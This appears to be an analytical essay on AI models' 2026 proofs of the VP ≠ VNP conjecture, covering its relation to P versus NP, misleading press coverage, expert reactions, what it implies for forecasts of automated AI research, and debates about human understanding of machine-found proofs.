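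According to the same article, Fortnow saw no progress towards P versus NP in OpenAI's October release, and Aaronson noticed that smaller results were missing, such as P = BPP, the claim that randomness never makes algorithms much faster. In June, Fortnow had suggested two warm-up problems that he considered "galactically simpler" than P ≠ NP. The first is to show that algorithms without randomness can solve every BPP problem in subexponential time, and the second is to show that satisfiability has no quadratic-time algorithm. Neither Fortnow's November post nor Aaronson's mentions a proof of either result.

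All three lower bounds that impressed Aaronson in November are algebraic, so the gap between polynomials and bits affects each of them. They are strong evidence that AI can find lower bounds that experts thought were decades away, but weak evidence that anyone has a method for Boolean circuits. Fortnow therefore has the better argument about methods, but his forecast is shakier because it assumes that the missing method won't be found. In the same June post, he complained that he couldn't get an AI to produce a full Lean proof of even a trivial fact about P, but by November AI models were writing hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean about circuits.

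Another algebraic lower bound would be less informative than a proof of one of Fortnow's warm-up problems or a superpolynomial lower bound for an NP problem against TC⁰ circuits, which have constant depth and may use majority gates. One of Fortnow's commenters pointed out in June that researchers had been stuck on the TC⁰ problem for almost 40 years.

### How the press described the connection

Several outlets presented the proofs as progress towards P versus NP. 张 wrote that the results could provide new ideas for solving it, which is a reasonable hope, and balanced this with Kanade's remark about new methods. A business news site then ran a one-paragraph version of 张's report that kept the hopeful sentence but left out Kanade's remark. 杨 (2026) gave the most accurate short account in *Anthropic、OpenAI 各自宣称证明代数复杂度猜想 VP≠VNP*, writing that the methods may inspire work on P versus NP but that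 the result doesn't settle it.

凤凰网 described VP versus VNP as an outer wall that has fallen, while the inner door of P versus NP remains shut. The image fits one route to P ≠ NP, which is to show that NP has no small circuits. By Bürgisser's theorem, that would also have proved VP ≠ VNP. A proof of P ≠ NP that concerns only algorithms might not require VP ≠ VNP, and knowing that VP ≠ VNP doesn't provide a way to prove P ≠ NP.

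The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) confuses two separate questions when it calls P versus NP "one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems and a nearly 50-year-old problem" posed by Valiant. Valiant's conjecture was never a Millennium Prize problem. Faisal describes the conjecture as asking whether every polynomial that can be "verified efficiently" can also be computed efficiently, which wrongly applies the definition of NP to VNP. A VNP polynomial is a sum over exponentially many cases, and the definition doesn't require an efficient way to verify it.

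新智元 relays a different kind of argument by the number theorist Jared Duker Lichtman. An OpenAI model had proved in eight pages that Landau–Siegel zeros, a hypothetical kind of exception in number theory, don't exist, and mathematicians soon shortened the proof to five. Lichtman wrote that the existence of such proofs strongly suggests P ≠ NP, since this one was so hard to find and so easy to check. But P versus NP is about how difficulty grows over infinitely many problems, which a single proof can't show. Mathematicians' long failure to find this proof shows only that their methods were slow, and the fact that a machine then found it is, if anything, evidence against his conclusion.

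The most consequential confusion is about encryption. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, correctly call VP versus VNP "a mathematical cousin" of P versus NP. But the summary attached to their article warns that if AI solves P versus NP, "everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets is at risk". Only a proof that P = NP could create that risk. The article makes this distinction and quotes the cryptographer Nicky Mouha, who says that even then almost all cryptography would be breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice. For example, an algorithm that takes $n^{100}$ steps runs in polynomial time but is too slow to use.

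If anything, VP ≠ VNP favors the security of encryption. Aaronson (2026), in *Every call*, an imagined phone conversation with a financial journalist, calls it "a step toward proving P ≠ NP", which might make it possible to prove modern cryptography secure. He adds that P ≠ NP is necessary for this but not sufficient. It would only mean that some instances of NP problems are hard, whereas encryption needs problems that are hard for randomly chosen keys. RSA, for example, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, which most researchers don't believe is NP-complete. A fast factoring algorithm would break RSA even if P ≠ NP.

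## Expert reactions and what the result shows about AI research

The day after the release, Fortnow called VP ≠ VNP "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year", and added that this says a lot for 2026. "For now" was a sensible qualification, because OpenAI posted its lower bound for matrix multiplication that evening, and Aaronson found that result even more surprising.

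That week, Aaronson came across a preprint by Yupan Liu, who had used AI to help prove that QIP(2) = PSPACE. This means that quantum interactive protocols with only two messages are as powerful as those with any polynomial number of messages. Aaronson writes that this would have been one of the top complexity results of 2025, but the competition was so strong by November 2026 that he had to remind himself it had happened.

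*New Scientist* asked researchers at British universities about VP ≠ VNP, and 张 relays their comments in Chinese. Tom Gur of Cambridge thinks the advance goes far beyond earlier techniques. He considers it a powerful tool for studying the difficulty of problems, but says researchers still have to find out how widely it applies. Ben Livshits of Imperial College London concluded that AI can now do research-level work in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

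Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column about AI and mathematics, reported on 3 December that many experts had seen the result as a prerequisite for resolving P versus NP, but that for now it mostly interests complexity theorists.

Neither 张 nor Quanta quotes Valiant or any specialists in arithmetic circuits, the people best placed to judge whether the key steps are new. Fortnow and Aaronson are complexity theorists, but neither works mainly on arithmetic circuits, and Aaronson wrote that he had so far understood little of the proofs. Gur's remark about techniques is therefore the most informative, but it is secondhand and gives no details.

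Aaronson wrote more about the event than about the mathematics. He compares it to Galileo first pointing a telescope at the stars, and is most struck that old questions now simply get answered, where researchers used to collect clues for decades. He says his readers can despise the AI companies "for bulldozing our garden", as long as they don't deny that the problems are getting solved. He now assumes that any proof directly from OpenAI or Anthropic is correct unless he learns otherwise. He had given some evidence for this on 20 November, when he noted that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had not held up.

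### The proofs of autumn 2026

VP ≠ VNP was one of several famous problems that AI models solved within three months:

| Announced | Result | Whose model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Solution of the Navier–Stokes problem about fluids | OpenAI |
| 6 October | Hundreds of papers, including faster matrix multiplication (exponent 9/4) | OpenAI |
| 26 October | Refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | Both |
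| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis | Anthropic (with Levent Alpöge) |
| 23 November | VP ≠ VNP | Both |
| 24 November | Proof that the exponent 9/4 is optimal | OpenAI |
| 2 December | Invariant subspace problem | Anthropic |

The last problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. Claude constructed an operator that doesn't.

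All of these came from the companies or, in Alpöge's case, from someone using their models. But on the same day as the VP ≠ VNP proofs, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all points of a network with the least total length. The problem had been open for decades. Aaronson quotes their statement that GPT-6.2 Astra generated the main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three researchers checked the argument and then simplified it.

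In one respect their paper is better evidence of what AI can do than the VP ≠ VNP proofs, because it names the model and describes what the humans did. It also shows that strong results don't always require a secret model and a company's computing budget.

### Was it an easy problem in disguise?

In the summer of 2026, Scientific American made a good case that AI was solving only the easier open problems. An AI model had proved that, in any suitable network, at most eight well-chosen loops can cover every connection exactly twice. The proof combined methods people had already tried and needed few new ideas. The magazine concluded that AI companies kept finding "easy" problems that only looked hard.

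Thomas Bloom, a mathematician whom The Decoder quoted that summer, held a similar view. He expected AI to solve more conjectures that need only existing theory, "plus a lot of patience and belief". He thought these were probably a small proportion of open problems, though nobody could tell in advance which ones.

VP ≠ VNP doesn't look like such a problem. Specialists had worked on it for 47 years, and some had built a research programme around it, but their best lower bound for general circuits was still barely above $n^2$. If Gur is right about the techniques, working longer with the existing ones would not have been enough.

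But Bloom's description could still fit. Strassen's spectrum, rank arguments and diagonalization are all decades old, and OpenAI's paper is only 30 pages long. Scientific American also cites the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who says that experts and students may spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. Something like this happened here, since much of the work before 2026 was on restricted circuits. Someone could conceivably have found a similar proof in the 1990s.

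What the result shows about AI research depends mostly on the compression step, which nobody has yet explained publicly. If specialists recognize the step as a clever use of a known trick, VP ≠ VNP was more accessible than they thought, but if it is a new idea, AI can supply new ideas for a central problem. Either way, Bloom's "small proportion" claim is harder to defend after this autumn. One surprisingly easy famous problem is plausible, but the table has seven rows of them, which suggests either that the category is large or that the models can now solve problems outside it.

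Luck is an unlikely explanation because the two companies' models produced separate proofs, although they could draw on much of the same literature. Besides finding the idea, Claude wrote the paper and its Lean version, so it can carry a long technical argument through to the end.

### From theorems to automated AI research

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. In November 2026 the group forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown.

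The proofs of VP ≠ VNP count most against one objection to this forecast, that AI can make researchers faster by writing their code but may not be able to come up with the ideas. Two models have now found proofs that experts had failed to find for 47 years.

However, mathematics is easier to automate than AI research, mainly because Lean can check proofs automatically. Scientific American links the companies' interest in mathematics to the field's objectivity. A reliable check makes even a low success rate useful. Suppose a model's attempts at a problem succeed only once in a thousand tries. With 5,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is over 99%, and Lean can identify the correct proof. A reviewer who accepts every correct attempt but also 1% of the wrong ones would accept about five correct attempts and 50 wrong ones, so about 90% of the accepted results would be wrong.

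Parts of AI research have a check that is nearly as good as checking a proof. Anyone can measure whether new code runs faster, or whether a training method gives lower error for the same amount of computation. But these measurements take time and computing power, and a method that works for small models may fail for large ones. Some questions have no reliable check, such as whether a model will behave well in untested situations. So the proof is better evidence of how well AI could design algorithms than of how well it could make models safe.

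A second difficulty is that the companies haven't disclosed the failures or costs behind the VP ≠ VNP proofs. OpenAI disclosed more about its Navier–Stokes result. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, the company used 10,000 agents. If all of them ran for the full 88 hours, they worked a total of 880,000 hours, or about 100 years. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) puts the computing cost in the millions of dollars.

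A company can afford to spend this much on a famous theorem, but not on each of the thousands of smaller decisions in a research project. If proving VP ≠ VNP took a similar effort, the result shows what AI can do at great expense, which is weaker evidence of what it will do in everyday research. Claude's much cheaper refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis suggests the cost need not be so high. Prices are also likely to fall, so this objection is more about when research will be automated than whether it can be.

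People also chose the problem, which Valiant had stated precisely in 1979. According to Axios, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company started work on Navier–Stokes after hearing rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem: "We were curious if ours could do it too." Finding a good question is a large part of research, and none of this autumn's famous results shows whether AI models can do that.

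This limits what the proof shows about independent AI scientists, but it matters less for the AI Futures Project's forecast. AI companies already know many of the things they want, such as cheaper training and fewer errors. If a person can state a goal in an afternoon and AI can do months of work on it, research goes much faster even if the AI never chooses a goal. The smaller choices within a project are a bigger concern for the forecast. Researchers must repeatedly judge which experiment to run next, and a proof attempt gives only partial evidence of how well AI can do that.

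Experts have recently predicted slower mathematical progress than occurred, which is a reason not to be too confident in slow forecasts. In January 2025, *Our Days Are Numbered*, a post on the blog Computational Complexity, predicted that AI would be able to check well-written human proofs with Lean in the "near future". Less than two years later, models were writing both the proofs and the Lean code. Gasarch recalls that in January 2026 he expected a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions, to take 10 to 20 years, but it took seven months.

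But these errors are about mathematics, where progress could be unusually fast for the reasons above. Aaronson takes this possibility seriously. On 20 November he wrote that many of the smartest people he knows expect AI to start improving itself in 12 to 18 months, close to the AI Futures Project's dates. Five days later he wrote that the week felt like the beginning of a singularity, but that he hoped it would "merely" be one for hard math problems.

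The proofs that VP ≠ VNP should make a forecast of automated AI research in 2027 somewhat more believable. They are weaker evidence than measurements of how fast AI companies' own research is going, because those measurements reflect the slow experiments and unclear results that proving a theorem doesn't involve.

### What is human understanding for?

Most complexity theorists already believed that VP ≠ VNP but lacked a method for proving it, so the answer alone told them little. Andrew Blumberg, a mathematician at Columbia University, made this point about an AI-found counterexample in Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. He imagines Moses coming down from the mountain with a tablet that reads "Cancer can be cured." Nobody would be satisfied, because people would want to know how.

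A reader can check every step of the two VP ≠ VNP papers without understanding the method they contain. Fortnow learned this in 1985 with a different proof, as he recounts in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026). His adviser, Michael Sipser, gave him a handwritten manuscript of Johan Håstad's switching lemma, a tool for proving that shallow circuits can't compute parity. Fortnow spent many hours checking every step, but when he began to present the details, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition. "I had nothing", Fortnow writes. He only really understood the lemma years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it.

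Lean has done for the November proofs roughly what Fortnow had done before that meeting. Stan Letovsky, who wrote a thesis in the 1980s on how computers might understand programs, suggests in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* that mathematicians could learn from software. He studied transcripts of programmers thinking aloud while they maintained code. Maintenance is a good test of understanding because a programmer has to know what each part is for before changing it. A similar test for VP ≠ VNP would be whether someone can say which step limits the exponent to 4/3, or adapt the argument to another polynomial.

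It's less obvious that humans have to pass this test themselves. Aaronson argues on practical grounds that they should. He has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in OpenAI's October papers would find new uses for them, some with practical value. But he also says that AI models could do the understanding and applying too. If they become better at this than people, his practical argument fails, and human understanding needs another justification.

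Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that people can't govern a world in which machines do most of the thinking if everyone defers to the machines' output. He concludes that society needs many people with mathematical training, in government and industry as well as universities, as a kind of defence in depth. This is more convincing as a reason to teach mathematics than as a reason to study the proof of VP ≠ VNP, because overseeing AI probably doesn't require knowing why the permanent is hard. Still, oversight needs people who can tell whether a formal statement means what its author says it means, and they learn to do that by reading proofs like this one.

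Others see understanding as the purpose of mathematics. Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, quotes Bill Thurston, who wrote that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." On this view, most of the work on VP ≠ VNP is still to be done.

Mathematicians may have little incentive to do this work. Bessis announced his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk and never wrote it up. He hoped a younger mathematician would develop it, but now thinks that by claiming the result he "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up." The AI proofs could have the same effect on a much larger scale, since academic careers reward people for proving theorems first and much less for explaining them. In *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Arpan Sadhukhan is excited by what AI may discover,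 but worries that brilliant results will pile up while fewer people have the motivation or ability to understand them.

In *Slow Maths* (2026), Isabelle Gallagher, the head of the French Mathematical Society, compares the use of AI in research to doping, and blames a culture that, even before AI, made heroes of people for their technical prowess and number of publications. Doping is a poor comparison for VP ≠ VNP, because an AI proof of an open problem adds a theorem that nobody had, while doping adds nothing that spectators need. The comparison works better for researchers who put their own names on results they can't explain.

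In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford argues that people should preserve the human ability to understand and explore mathematics, but should not leave problems unsolved just to protect a familiar way of working. He also thinks many critics confuse their fear for their jobs with the aims of mathematics. This seems right about VP ≠ VNP. People who would have enjoyed searching for a proof can no longer be first, but they and others now have two proofs to study if they want to know why the permanent is hard.

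Braverman expects mathematicians to change what they value. A difficult proof used to show that its author had skill and insight, so mathematicians could often judge a problem's importance by its difficulty. Now that machines can produce proofs easily, mathematicians have to judge importance directly. He compares this to appraisers lowering the price of gold after someone invents alchemy, which nobody would call cheating.

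Universities already face a version of this problem in hiring. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a statement by a group of theoretical computer scientists, who recommend that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test much more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them, for example in a talk at the blackboard. Under such rules, the ability to explain difficult mathematics would count for more, although a young researcher who can explain the proof of VP ≠ VNP would still get no credit for discovering it.

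AI may help with the explaining too. Fortnow points out that readers who get stuck can now ask a model, and that Claude writes up proofs better than OpenAI's unreleased model does. He also thinks critics of the October papers forget how badly humans often write, and admits that he gave up on fully understanding some famous human proofs, including the original proof of the PCP theorem. Simpler proofs sometimes come later, as when Irit Dinur found one for that theorem. Gasarch expects people to read the AI proofs, repair them where necessary and write enlightening versions, though he says this will take time. Aaronson thinks it may take years.
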